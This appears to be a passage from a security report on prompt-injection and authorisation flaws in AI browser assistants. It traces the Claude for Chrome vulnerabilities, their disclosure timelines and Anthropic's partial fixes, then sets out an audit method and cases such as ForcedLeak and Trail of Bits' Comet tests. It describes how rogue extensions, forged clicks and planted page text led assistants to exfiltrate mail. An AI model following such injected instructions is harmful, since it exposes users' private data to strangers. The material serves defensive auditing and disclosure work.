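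This exercise exaggerates the harm because deadlines also change how vendors behave. Microsoft might have fixed CoSnitch in three months if Varonis had announced a date. Nothing in the accounts suggests that Varonis did, and the eight-month delay is the sort that led Project Zero to adopt a public deadline. Pressure doesn't always work, however. PromptArmor messaged Atlassian repeatedly without result before it published.

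The case for publishing early is stronger when users can act on the news. Ravia wrote that, as far as Aim knew, no administrator's setting or change in behaviour would have prevented EchoLeak, so a company could only switch Copilot off or accept the risk. With CoSnitch, Ana could have disconnected her Gmail account from Copilot in a minute. A notice in January that named the product and advised users to disconnect what they didn't need would have helped her for seven months. It might also have pointed attackers towards the flaw, although Reprompt had already drawn attention to it.

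Rovo's customers could only partly protect themselves. According to Varonis, they can't fully remove the assistant. Until PromptArmor published its report, they also could not have known that the setting they might have relied on did not work. After that, they could disconnect services and keep legal or personnel files out of Rovo's reach.

None of the published accounts describes a real attack. Microsoft's records list SearchLeak and CoSnitch as not exploited, and Varonis saw no sign that anyone had used CoSnitch. This is a reasonable argument for long embargoes, since the months of silence seem to have passed without harm. But Varonis also says that the data left through requests that looked like Copilot's ordinary work, so a customer's security software would probably not have detected an attack. Microsoft is better placed to detect attacks than the maker of installed software because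 it can search its own servers' logs, but nobody outside the company can repeat that search.

Once a vendor has finished fixing a flaw on its own servers, there is much less reason to delay publication, because users have nothing to install. Varonis published CoSnitch on the day of the fix, while RovoBlast and the flaw in ChatGPT's outbound channel were published 30 and 38 days after their fixes. It is worth waiting a few days to confirm that the repair works, as the failed repairs to Comet showed. A longer delay makes sense if the finder knows that a related flaw is still open. Varonis was in that position in January 2026, when it published Reprompt while its CoSnitch report was still pending at Microsoft.

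## Whether a patch closes the boundary: Claude for Chrome, 2025 to 2026

Between December 2025 and September 2026, four security companies showed that someone other than the user could give instructions to Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. At first, any website could do this. After Anthropic's first patch, an attacker needed another extension in the same browser, and later patches limited what that extension could request. All the reports concern the same authorisation boundary, where Claude's extension determines whether a request comes from its user.

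The extension, which Anthropic now calls Claude in Chrome, opens the assistant in a side panel. Claude can read pages, click, type and move between sites using the user's existing logins. According to *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025), Anthropic opened the pilot to its Max subscribers on 24 November 2025 and to all paid plans on 18 December. The first of these reports reached Anthropic eight days later.

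### ShadowPrompt: trusting every claude.ai subdomain

Chrome lets the developer of an extension list the websites that may send it messages. Anthropic's list included claude.ai and all its subdomains. Koi, a company that monitors browser extensions for businesses, found that one type of message could carry a prompt, which Claude followed as if the user had typed it. Anthropic had built this message type for a demonstration aimed at new users.

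One of the subdomains ran CAPTCHA software from another company, Arkose Labs. CAPTCHAs are puzzles that distinguish people from automated programs. An old version of the software was still online, and it didn't check which website had sent it a message or remove code from text before displaying it. A hostile website could therefore run its own code on the subdomain and give Claude instructions from there. Just by opening the hotel page, Ana would have let a stranger read her documents or send email as her.

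Koi called the flaw ShadowPrompt. Anthropic repaired the extension by accepting messages only from the exact origin, claude.ai itself over https.

| Date | Step | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2025 | Koi reports the flaw to Anthropic | 0 |
| 27 December | Anthropic confirms it | 1 |
| 15 January 2026 | Anthropic releases the repaired extension | 20 |
| 27 January | Anthropic closes the report | 32 |
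| 29 January | Anthropic reopens it to protect people with older versions | 34 |
| 3 February | Koi reports the CAPTCHA flaw to Arkose Labs | 39 |
| 19 February | Arkose Labs fixes it | 55 |
| 24 February | Koi's final retest succeeds and the report closes | 60 |
| 26 March | Koi publishes | 90 |

Anthropic took 20 days to finish its repair, and Arkose Labs took 16 days after Koi told it about the CAPTCHA flaw. If Koi had told both companies on 26 December and Arkose Labs had worked at the same speed, the flaw would have been fixed by 11 January, before Anthropic's repair was ready. Koi praised Anthropic's security team for its speed. Reopening the report was also a good decision, because anyone with an old copy of the extension was still exposed through the supplier's page.

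The January fix blocked the largest group of possible attackers, everyone with a website. But the extension still treated any code running at claude.ai as its user, and the message from the demonstration could still carry any prompt.

### ClaudeBleed: trusting whatever runs on the right page

Many extensions run scripts in the pages people visit. An ad blocker does this to remove ads, and a shopping extension might do it to look for discount codes. Chrome can run such a script as part of the page itself. A message the script sends from a claude.ai page then comes from the correct origin, even though Anthropic didn't write the script.

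LayerX, a browser security company, reported this flaw on 27 April 2026, 102 days after Anthropic introduced the strict origin check. It became known as ClaudeBleed. LayerX used the same demonstration message as Koi, and its test extension had no special permissions. The extension used Claude to share a private Google Drive file with an outsider, send email and copy code from a private GitHub repository.

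Two further weaknesses made the attack more powerful. Claude asked for approval before sensitive actions but didn't tie each approval to a specific action, so a script could give consent in Ana's place. Claude also judged what a button would do partly from its label, which a script on the page could change. Fixing these weaknesses would require making each approval valid only once and for one action, and checking what an action does without relying on the page's description.

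How much this matters depends on what the rogue extension could already do. An extension with access to every site can read Ana's webmail directly, so controlling Claude gives it little beyond a way to hide its involvement. But an extension that saves copies of chats might have access only to claude.ai, and ClaudeBleed would let it reach her mailbox, her documents and any other site where she is signed in, which Chrome's permissions are meant to prevent.

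Anthropic answered the next day that the report duplicated an earlier one. It said developers had already merged a fix that removed the part of the extension that received these messages, and that the fix would be in an upcoming release. Version 1.0.70 came out on 6 May, nine days after LayerX's report, but LayerX found that it still contained that part. Anthropic had instead added approval requests in the side panel for actions such as opening a site or summarizing a page.

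The side panel was a sensible place for the requests, because other extensions can't run scripts there. But the requests did not protect users who had chosen the "Act without asking" mode. LayerX also found that an attacker could start a separate session that behaved as if the user had chosen that mode, because the extension didn't check how the session had started. CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension* reported that the repair was incomplete, and Anthropic did not answer the publication's request for comment.

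LayerX wanted the extension to authenticate each sender, for example with signed messages. Signatures alone seem unlikely to work, because other code on the claude.ai page could probably access any secret the page holds. A more certain fix would be for the extension to accept no commands from the page, which is roughly what Anthropic promised in its reply of 28 April. Alternatively, the page could suggest a task and Ana could confirm it in the panel. Version 1.0.70 came close to this second design, but a mode setting could switch the confirmation off.

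### The Manifold reports: a fixed list of tasks

The Hacker News reports that Anthropic went further in May, stopping the page from supplying its own text and limiting it to nine tasks written into the extension. LayerX could still send arbitrary instructions to version 1.0.70, so Anthropic probably added this limit in one of the next two versions.

Three of the tasks are practice exercises for new users. Another three work with DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow, and the remaining three read the user's Gmail, calendar, and latest Google document with its comments. The patch was a substantial improvement because a rogue extension could no longer tell Claude to send a file to a stranger. However, according to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026), the patch did not change who could make requests.

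Ax Sharma, head of research at Manifold Security, who had commented on ClaudeBleed for CyberScoop, examined the repair. Claude's extension started one of the nine tasks when it detected a click on a certain button at claude.ai. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script, but the extension didn't check, so another extension could fake the user's click. Manifold says one added line would reject scripted clicks. This would be an easy stopgap, because the page would still control where the button appears and what it looks like.

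Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 on CVSS, a common severity scale, when Claude asks before acting, and 9.6 when it doesn't. The second rating seems high for this flaw alone. An attacker could start a preset task but couldn't write its instructions, and the published accounts don't show any of these tasks sending a user's mail to an attacker. But TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript* describes one task that clicks unsubscribe links in promotional email and another that alters sales leads in Salesforce. Any task that opens the inbox also exposes Claude to text from strangers, which carries the usual risk of prompt injection.

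Manifold's second finding was that the side panel took its permission mode from its own internal address. If the address included a certain setting, the panel began work without asking for permission and showed a warning only after the session had started. Manifold acknowledged that outsiders could not exploit this directly, because only the extension could build such an address. It recommended that the panel always start in the mode that asks for permission.

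Manifold reported both problems on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged the reports the next day and later closed both. It closed the click report because it was tracking the underlying trust problem under the ClaudeBleed report, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix." It classed the other report as informative because the extension used the setting only for tasks that the user had told it to run unattended.

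Anthropic had a reasonable case on the second finding, since an attacker would have needed another flaw to exploit it. Vendors that treated every such flaw as urgent would have very long queues. But ShadowPrompt had also combined two flaws, neither of which would have exposed Ana's mail on its own. That was a good reason to make the change Manifold recommended, even if the report didn't earn a reward.

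On 7 July, 47 days after the report, Manifold checked version 1.0.80. Anthropic had released eight versions since the one Manifold first tested, and the code behind both findings had not changed. The Hacker News unpacked the same version, searched all 90 code files and confirmed that both checks were still missing. By 14 July it had found no CVE and no advisory from Anthropic.

### The new side panel and the general release

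Manifold's July test can't show whether the click flaw still exists, because Anthropic has since changed the panel. Washenko (2026), in *Claude Cowork can now run in a Chrome sidebar*, dates the change to 12 August, when the panel began to run Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer tasks. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, Max, Ultra and Team subscribers have the new panel, and Pro subscribers are getting it gradually. Enterprise customers keep the old panel until an administrator turns on Cowork in the cloud. If the click flaw survived in the old panel, it could still affect Enterprise customers who use it.

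On 26 August Anthropic announced that the extension was generally available. The announcement, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, is about prompt injection and doesn't mention the reports from LayerX or Manifold. Anthropic tested its models against attacks from professional testers. Without extra safeguards, the attacks that reached the model succeeded 17.6% of the time against the older Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5. With all safeguards on, none succeeded against Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5.

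These results are good, but they concern a different boundary: whether Claude follows a stranger's text when it finds that text in a page or an email. In ClaudeBleed and the click flaw, the request arrived through the channel reserved for Claude's user. The probes that Anthropic was already using in November 2025 scan what Claude reads while it works, so they would not necessarily examine such a request. A newer classifier compares each action with what the user originally asked for, but if the request came from another extension, the action would match it.

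Anthropic still had sound reasons to put prompt injection first, since an attacker can do it with just a page or an email that Claude reads and doesn't need a rogue extension. *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* (Borah, 2026) describes an attack presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2026 in which a request to summarize an inbox was enough for an attacker to take the user's Gmail data and share their Google Drive.

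The August release also weakened one argument for treating the click flaw as less urgent. In July, users had to approve the forged task before Claude read anything, unless they had switched approvals off. The new panel starts in a mode where Claude approves actions it judges safe. The table is based on Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*.

| Mode now | Name in July | What happens before Claude acts |
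|---|---|---|
| Manually approve | Ask before acting | The user approves a plan or an action |
| Automatically approve (default in the new panel) | None | A classifier checks each action and blocks it or asks the user if it seems unsafe |
| Skip all approvals | Act without asking | Nothing checks the action automatically |

Automatic approval is safer than skipping all checks, and perhaps safer in practice than a manual mode in which people click "Allow" out of habit. The classifier also checks for signs that data is leaving the user's accounts, so it might prevent the worst results of a forged request. In every mode, Claude must ask before it changes permission settings, grants an authorisation or enters sensitive information, but the guide doesn't include reading an inbox among these actions. If a scripted click can still start the Gmail task in the new panel, the classifier is the only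 check that could keep Claude from reading Ana's mail.

Borah, who works for the security company Akto, wrote on 4 September that both ShadowPrompt and ClaudeBleed were closed. Koi's retest of the fix supports this for ShadowPrompt. For ClaudeBleed, Borah cites only the fix in version 1.0.70, and adds that researchers bypassed it within a day.

Another report about the same boundary came twelve days later. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) describes work by Forever Security, a company that protects employees' computers, on Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude's extension. In each product, the assistant accepts commands from one trusted web page. An extension with two common permissions could insert its own code into that page and command the assistant. In Claude's case, it could control the agent but couldn't read local files or turn on the camera, both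 of which it could do in Chrome.

The same mistake appeared in five products, which suggests that the problem is hard, or at least easy to overlook. But Google and Microsoft each published a CVE and a version number for their fixes, so their customers can check whether they are protected. The Claude flaw has no CVE. Anthropic paid $600 for the finding, while Google paid $7,000 and Microsoft paid $5,000. The payment indicates that Anthropic considered the report valid more than three months after telling Manifold that a complete fix was pending.

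Users can avoid the boundary for some tasks by using the browser built into the Cowork desktop app. Constantin (2026), in *Claude now has its own browser*, reports that Anthropic added it on 27 August and turned it on by default. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser*, it is separate from the user's own tabs and logins. A rogue extension in Ana's Chrome should therefore have no direct way into it. Anthropic recommends that people who prefer Claude's Chrome extension use a separate browser profile with no access to sensitive accounts. This would also help Ana if she installed no other extensions in that profile.

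### Dispatch: from a web session to the desktop

Dispatch, another Anthropic product, was built on a similar assumption, with more serious consequences. It lets people send tasks from a phone to Claude Desktop, a program that can run commands on their computer. Weizman, a researcher at Forever Security, showed in *ThisBash Escape*, published on 4 November, that Dispatch also accepted tasks from an ordinary signed-in session at claude.ai. An extension that controlled the claude.ai page could therefore get commands run outside the browser. Weizman demonstrated this with a harmless program on a single computer.

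The desktop program didn't check that the person at the keyboard wanted the command. It asked for approval, but the request appeared on the web page, which the extension controlled. Weizman argues that a signed-in session is "not, by itself, evidence that the user authorized a command". A repair would have the user approve each pairing of two devices, and would show requests for risky commands on the computer that will run them, where scripts on a web page can't answer.

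Forever Security reported the flaw on 14 May, a week before Manifold's reports. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) gives the later dates. Anthropic accepted the flaw as valid on 19 May but closed the report as a duplicate of something it had found itself. On 13 October, 152 days after the report, it told the researchers that it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of October. Forever Security published its findings three weeks later and said the flaw could still be exploited.

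Anthropic had not retired Dispatch by 6 November. The help page, which the company had updated at the end of October, didn't mention retirement. Dispatch was closed to new users, but existing users on some plans could "keep using it for now."

Removing a feature fully fixes the flaw in that feature, and is defensible if few people need it. It is less satisfactory if other features rely on the same assumption. Weizman says that Cowork sessions and a remote-control feature of Claude Code have the same weakness, although the November account includes no test of either. If Weizman is right about Cowork, the August change to the side panel may have replaced the old code without changing whom Claude trusts.

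### What a duplicate closure conceals

Anthropic closed the ClaudeBleed, click and Dispatch reports because it already had a record of each problem. Closing duplicate reports is normal practice, and it is fair to users if the fix planned for the earlier report would also stop the attack described in the later one.

Anthropic's plan for ClaudeBleed met that condition, because removing the part that received the messages would have stopped LayerX's attack, but the version it released did not meet it. For the click flaw, Anthropic told Manifold that the earlier report was still open. The Hacker News found that the internal report meant to cover the fix was marked as resolved before 9 June, yet a month later the extension still accepted scripted clicks. "Resolved" might have meant that a fix was coming or that Anthropic considered the remaining risk acceptable, and nobody outside the company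 can tell which.

Closing reports as duplicates also makes repair times look shorter. The nine days for ClaudeBleed are counted from LayerX's report, but Anthropic had an earlier report of the same issue and hasn't published its date. The 152 days before Anthropic announced its plan for Dispatch are also a minimum, because the company had found the problem before Forever Security reported it.

Koi's case shows a better way to close a report. Koi tested the repaired extension on 18 January. Anthropic closed the report on 27 January but reopened it two days later, and kept it open until Koi had retested everything on 24 February and confirmed the fixes. Anthropic closed Manifold's click report while the flaw still worked. It could keep its rule on duplicates and still tell each finder when the earlier report was opened, what repair it plans and when the finder may test it.

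### Staged repair or missed variants

On a favourable reading, Anthropic repaired a difficult problem in stages. The first repair shut out ordinary websites, the second put approvals where other extensions couldn't reach them, and the third stopped attackers from choosing their own wording. A complete repair is harder because the browser reports which page sent a message but not who wrote the code that sent it. While Anthropic worked on that, the remaining attack needed a rogue extension and, by default, a click from the user. Anthropic also answered Koi, LayerX and Manifold within a day, and none of the accounts describes a real attack.

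The less favourable reading is that Anthropic fixed each reported route without searching for the others. Koi, LayerX and Manifold all got in through features built to introduce new users to the product. Searching for variants of the same mistake after Koi's report would have meant checking who else could run code at claude.ai and what else could start a task from there. Those checks would have led to ClaudeBleed and probably to the missing click check.

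Anthropic's replies count against part of this criticism. It knew about the ClaudeBleed problem before LayerX reported it, and it had found the Dispatch flaw itself. This suggests that Anthropic was looking for related flaws but was slow to fix the ones it found. Users were exposed either way, but the remedy for slow fixes is deadlines for flaws the company finds itself, rather than a better search for variants.

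Staged repair is a convincing explanation up to the middle of May, but it explains less well why eight further releases lacked a one-line check for scripted clicks. Anthropic may have decided not to patch a panel it was about to replace, since the Cowork panel arrived 36 days after version 1.0.80. But Anthropic was shipping those releases anyway, and the check would have protected people until the new panel arrived.

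Some of the evidence that would decide between the readings is inside Anthropic. The most useful item is the date of the earlier report behind ClaudeBleed. If that report came before 15 January, Anthropic knew the strict origin check would not be enough when it released it. If it came after Koi's publication on 26 March, LayerX's report was probably one of several that followed the news, and a repair within a few weeks looks reasonable. The code history would show whether developers merged the removal promised on 28 April and, if so, who reversed it and why. The internal report would show whether anyone repeated Manifold's test before marking the problem resolved.

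Outsiders can obtain the rest, because Anthropic distributes the extension through a public store and anyone can unpack it, as The Hacker News did in July. They could test whether a scripted click still starts a task in both the old and new panels of the current version. If Anthropic added the check in August, the delay looks like part of a planned replacement. If scripted clicks still work in the new panel, Anthropic rebuilt it without fixing the flaw Manifold described in May.

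## How an audit for cross-domain access is done

Anthropic repaired the boundary around Claude's extension one route at a time, usually after an outsider had reported the route. An audit for cross-domain access starts with all the routes at once. The vendor writes down every way one website, service or customer could reach another through the assistant, decides which of these paths to forbid, and then tries to use the forbidden ones. The work goes in this order:

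1. List every origin, message channel, access token and outgoing route.
2. Record who may trigger each action, and on whose data.
3. Mark every place where text from strangers gets in.
4. Choose the paths to forbid and test each one.
5. Search for variants of every mistake the tests uncover.
6. Repair the product and test it again.
7. Keep the tests and run them on later releases.

### Listing the connections

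For Ana's assistant, the list of origins includes the hotel site, her webmail, and every host name that may send the extension a message or supply an image for its answers. The auditor expands each wildcard entry into the host names that exist today and notes who runs each one and when its registration expires. A supplier may run some of these hosts, as with the CAPTCHA subdomain involved in ShadowPrompt.

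Message channels link the product's own parts, such as a web page and an extension, or a phone and a desktop program. Each channel needs a check on the sender. In its November 2025 version, Model Context Protocol (2025) clarified that a server working over the web must refuse any request with an invalid Origin header, which identifies the site a browser request came from. An auditor can test this by sending such a request. Checking the Origin header would not have stopped ClaudeBleed, so the list should also name everything that can run code on a permitted site.

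For each token, the auditor records which service issued it, which server may accept it, what it permits and when it expires. The auditor also lists the routes by which data can leave, which is harder because many of them aren't obvious ways to send data. Besides email and forms, the list should include the image loading, links and host-name lookups that carried data out of Copilot and ChatGPT.

### Who may trigger what

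The auditor then lists each action with its caller and the owner of the data. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives an exact test for these entries. Let R be the set of permitted (party, resource) pairs. An agent acts as a confused deputy when it opens a resource for a user and (agent, resource) is in R but (user, resource) is not. In the paper's example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks for everyone's salaries, and the agent uses its own access to answer.

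If the auditor enters Ana as the user, the test misses the hotel review attack, because Ana may read her own mail. The auditor has to enter the review's author, a stranger, instead. The pair (stranger, mailbox) is not in R, so the test then flags the attack. The list of callers should therefore include everyone whose text the assistant reads, as well as everyone who can log in.

An agent can also drop a task's limits when it hands work to another agent. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user lets an assistant summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a payment request, which the assistant passes to a finance agent without mentioning that the task is read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. An auditor should follow the task through every handover and check that the original limit still applies at the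 end.

### Where strangers' text gets in

Web pages, emails, shared documents and calendar invitations can all contain text from strangers. Tool descriptions are a less obvious entry point. Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, found that a malicious MCP server can plant instructions in them, and these reach the model before anyone has used a tool. The list should therefore include even Ana's unused connectors.

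An auditor with access to the code can trace how outside text enters the prompt. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) did this for Browser Use, an open-source project that lets a model operate a browser. The program put the web page's HTML at the end of the prompt, where models tend to give it extra weight, and its standing instructions did not mark the page as untrusted.

The form in which an assistant reads a page also matters. The assistant may receive the HTML, a simplified text version, a screenshot, or the accessibility tree, an outline that browsers produce for screen readers. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that converting a page between these forms can remove or alter a planted instruction. Its benchmark contains 32,187 instructions that a deployed browser agent had encountered on real websites, in addition to older test cases. In 24.4% of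 all cases, the instruction and the page shared no language, most often because the instruction was in English and the page wasn't. A test that uses only English pages in HTML would therefore miss much of what assistants encounter.

### Six domains and thirty pairs

Suppose Ana's assistant can reach six domains: the hotel site, her mail, her documents, her calendar, her work chat and her bank. Each domain can affect the five others, which gives 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs. A pair covers every case where something the assistant reads at the first domain influences what it opens, sends or changes at the second. In the table, "ask" means that Ana must confirm, and a question mark means that the vendor hasn't decided yet.

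| From / to | Hotel | Mail | Documents | Calendar | Chat | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | — | Ask | Forbid | Ask | Forbid | Forbid |
| Mail | Forbid | — | ? | ? | ? | Forbid |
| Documents | Forbid | ? | — | ? | ? | Forbid |
| Calendar | Ask | ? | ? | — | ? | Forbid |
| Chat | Forbid | ? | ? | ? | — | Forbid |
| Bank | Forbid | Forbid | Ask | Forbid | Forbid | — |

The vendor has decided on 18 pairs, forbidding 14 and requiring confirmation for four. Nothing may trigger a payment, because the harm would be large and Ana can easily pay a bill herself. The path from the hotel site to her mail is allowed with confirmation, since she might want to compare the reviews with her booking. Stealing her mail through a hotel review would require both that path and the one from her mail back to the hotel site. The vendor forbids the second, so a mistaken click on "allow" would not be enough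 to send her messages to the site.

An attacker would probably send the stolen mail to a server that isn't in the table, so the vendor needs a default rule that forbids every destination it hasn't listed.

Allowing an undecided pair can open a way around a ban. Many users would like flight details copied from mail to their calendar, so the vendor might allow that. But the calendar can pass dates to the hotel site with Ana's confirmation, and text from her mail could then reach the site the same way, in two steps, despite the ban. Six domains have 120 such two-step paths (6 × 5 × 4). One fix is to label copied text with its source, so that a sentence from the mailbox still counts as mail when it appears in the calendar.

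Now suppose a developer replaces the hotel's host name with a wildcard for all the hotel company's subdomains, which adds three hosts: a help desk run by a supplier, an image server and an old campaign site. The nine domains now form 72 ordered pairs, 42 more than before. Twelve of the new pairs connect the hotel company's hosts with each other, and the table has no rule for them. The other 30 inherit the hotel site's rules. Nine of those 30 are open if Ana confirms, and one of these nine lets her calendar entries reach the supplier's help desk, which nobody at the vendor considered. The number of pairs will grow whenever the hotel company creates another subdomain, even if the assistant doesn't change.

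### Testing a forbidden path

To test the path from mail to the hotel site, an auditor can use the test mailbox and privately hosted page that a researcher would use for a report. The auditor adds a unique marker to one message and gives the assistant an ordinary task. If the marker reaches the page's server, the path is open, whatever the assistant wrote in its summary. As a control, the auditor repeats the test with a copy of the page that lacks the planted text. Chen and colleagues built their benchmark from such pairs. If mail also leaks in the test with the clean page, prompt injection isn't the cause, and the auditor should look for a missing permission check.

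The audit has to test the whole product. Chen and colleagues found that some models recognise a planted instruction when asked to look for one, but follow it while working on a task. *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (2025) describes a tool that automatically generates test cases and runs them in a live browser, which is closer to real use than feeding text to a model.

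The wording of the test instructions strongly affects the result. Some of the collected instructions succeeded on only a few percent of tasks when the team replayed them unchanged. After an automated attacker revised them in response to the assistant's behaviour, success averaged 78.79% across the assistants tested and reached 95.41% for one. An auditor who tries only a fixed list of instructions could easily mark an open path as closed.

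The auditor should count a path as open if only the model's judgement protects it. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that filters and similar defences usually make an attack less likely to succeed without eliminating that class of attack, and that even a small failure rate is unacceptable for an assistant with access to email or a bank. A vendor may reasonably accept that risk for a path from a hotel site to a calendar, but it needs to block a path to a bank in ordinary code.

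### Tokens, redirects and customer accounts

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has security rules specific enough to use as a checklist. A token should name its audience, the server that may accept it. MCP's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the client to request a token for a particular server and the server to reject tokens intended for others. To test this, an auditor can present a valid test token for the calendar server to the mail server, which should refuse it. Not every authorisation server can add the audience to a token, so the auditor should inspect real tokens as well as the client's code.

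The MCP server must not forward the client's token to the service behind it, and needs a separate token for that service. Otherwise, according to Model Context Protocol, the service may trust a token that nobody has checked, and its logs may attribute the request to the wrong party. Comparing the token the server receives with the one it sends would reveal whether it is forwarding the client's token.

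The protocol's main example of a confused deputy is a proxy server that may connect many programs to one outside service under a single identity. Once Ana has agreed, the outside service may store her consent to that identity and skip the consent prompt next time, even when the request comes from a program that an attacker has registered. To prevent this, the proxy must record which programs each user has approved and check that record before contacting the outside service. An auditor can register a second test program and check that Ana's earlier consent doesn't carry over to it.

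A redirect address specifies where the browser delivers the result of such a request, so an attacker who can change it receives the result. The proxy must show this address on its consent page and accept it only if it exactly matches the registered one, without wildcards. An assistant that uses several authorisation servers must also check which one sent each response. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July 2026 version requires clients to verify the issuer's name if the response includes it. This check gives no protection when an honest server omits the name, so the auditor must also check whether the servers include it.

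Permissions can be too broad even when every program follows the protocol. The guidance recommends starting with a few low-risk permissions and adding others when a task needs them. But if the server doesn't specify which permissions it requires, the client requests every permission the server supports and leaves the user and the authorisation server to narrow the request. Ana's assistant could then receive a token that lets it delete her mail when it only needs to read it.

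The audit needs a separate test of whether one customer can reach another's data, because the protocol itself no longer has sessions as of the July 2026 version. A server that keeps data between requests now gives the client a handle for it, such as a shopping cart number. The server must not treat possession of the handle as proof of identity. The guidance recommends, but does not require, storing the data under both the handle and the user's verified identity. The auditor signs in as one customer and presents another customer's handle, which should produce an error. Akamai, an internet security company, says that the new version removes some old risks, including session hijacking, but leaves developers to build critical boundaries themselves.

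### ForcedLeak: a lapsed domain on the allowlist

In July 2025, the security company Noma found a leak in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents that work with customer records. The leak affected companies using Web-to-Lead, which collects enquiries through a public form (The Hacker News, 2025). Text that a stranger entered in the form went into the customer database. When an employee asked Agentforce about the enquiry, the agent treated the text as an instruction, which could make it put other customers' details in the address of an image.

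Salesforce had an allowlist of sites from which the page could load images. According to the software developer Willison, it still included all subdomains of a domain whose registration had expired. Noma registered the domain, which anyone could have bought for as little as $5, and received the leaked test data in its own server logs. The entry was probably safe when Salesforce added it, but Salesforce had no recurring check that it still owned every domain on the list.

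Noma reported the flaw on 28 July. Salesforce began enforcing a new control 42 days later, on 8 September, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. Salesforce regained the domain, corrected the image allowlist, and then began blocking agents' output to any address outside a list of "Trusted URLs". It accurately described this control as protection "after a successful prompt injection", since the repair blocked the route for sending data out but an agent could still mistake text in a form for an instruction.

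The new control is also an allowlist, so it needs the check that was missing from the old one. PromptArmor advises companies adding their own entries not to use wildcards that cover sites where untrusted people can post, and to block images from a domain unless the agent needs to show them.

### Trail of Bits' audit of Comet

Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to test Comet before its launch. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* describes the audit, including tests from April 2025. The team began with a threat model, a map of where the product keeps data, how the data moves and where an attacker could interfere. It divided Comet into two trust zones: the user's computer, with its browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which hosted the chat and agent sessions.

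The team then examined the assistant's tools for fetching web addresses, controlling the browser and searching the browsing history. These tools created the data paths between the zones. Anyone who could control them could take data from accounts where the user was signed in, or act as the user. The testers therefore knew from the map what to attack before they wrote any test pages.

The auditors developed four techniques and combined them into five working attacks. In each attack, when the user asked for a summary of a hostile page, Comet's assistant sent the user's Gmail messages to an outside server. All four techniques gave text on the page false authority by presenting it as directions for writing the summary, a security measure, a system message or a request from the user. Comet had no reliable way to check where an instruction came from.

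The attacks also worked because Comet lacked two checks unrelated to how the text was worded. In four of the five, an address on the hostile site redirected to Gmail, and Comet did not check whether the final destination fitted the task. In all five, Comet let the assistant put private text into a request to the attacker's server. In the table for Ana's assistant, these are the paths from the hotel site to her mail and back.

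One attack worked only because the testers had accidentally misspelled some words in it. When they corrected the spelling, the assistant recognised the text as fraudulent and ignored it. If they had spelled everything correctly the first time, they might have recorded a pass even though both checks were missing.

Trail of Bits made five recommendations to companies that build AI into their products:

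- Map the trust boundaries and data flows before deployment.
- Give system instructions, the user's input and outside content separate levels of trust, with different rules for checking each.
- Test regularly with a library of injection techniques, including attacks that take several steps.
- Give the assistant only the permissions it needs, and audit what it can actually reach.
- Validate, clean and monitor the text that goes into the model, as with any other untrusted input.

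These are sensible but more general than the findings. None of them includes checking the destination again after a redirect, or limiting which addresses an assistant may send data to. Either measure would have stopped most of the attacks, even if the assistant had treated everything on the page as trustworthy.

Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, said the audit helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch" and that the threat model now guides its own testing. Trail of Bits' account includes no retest results, and Brave found another route from a web page to a Comet user's mail that July. By December, according to Evoke Security (2025), Comet asked for confirmation before actions such as sending email or placing an order.

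Perplexity also built a detector for planted instructions. The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* gives its detection rate as 91%, according to the company, compared with 85% for GPT-5. Perplexity has since trained better detectors on the real attacks that Chen, Polley and colleagues collected and published. A detector helps with the second and fifth recommendations, but it doesn't limit what the assistant can reach when an attack gets past it.

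### Chrome's limits on an agent's origins

Google chose to limit what the agent can reach. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design called Agent Origin Sets, which gives each session two lists of origins. The agent may read content from origins on the read-only list, and it may also click and type on origins on the read-writable list. If a page embeds a frame from an origin on neither list, the browser doesn't show that frame to the model.

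When Chrome's agent tries to visit a new origin, a gating function decides whether the task calls for it. The function doesn't see the content of web pages, so a hostile page can't give it instructions directly. Chrome also restricts web addresses that the model writes itself to known, public ones. This restriction targets the route used against Comet to send data out.

An auditor can check these limits without interpreting the model's behaviour. The auditor gives the agent a task, records the two lists, and searches the model's input for content from any origin not on them. Any such content, or any click outside the read-writable list, means that a limit has failed. Parker notes that people can audit the design within the browser, which is an advantage over a defence that succeeds only some of the time.

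The choice of origins is harder to audit because a model makes it. If the gating function puts Ana's bank on the list for a hotel booking, Chrome will enforce that list even though it is wrong. An auditor therefore needs a second set of tests that covers many ordinary tasks, and has to judge which origins each task needs.

The lists are also less precise than a table of pairs. Say Ana asks the agent to book a hotel using dates from her calendar and a discount code from her mail. Calendar and mail are read-only, and the hotel site is read-writable, so data can move to the hotel site from either one. The table forbids the transfer from mail, but the lists can't forbid it while the task needs both sites. Chrome partly makes up for this by asking for confirmation before some steps, such as payments and messages.

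The first version Google released tracked only the read-writable list. If all three of Ana's sites had to go on that list, data could move along six paths instead of two. Parker explained that Google wanted to see how the limits affected real tasks before tightening them. Google offers up to $20,000 to researchers who show they can break these boundaries.

### Variants, repairs and retests

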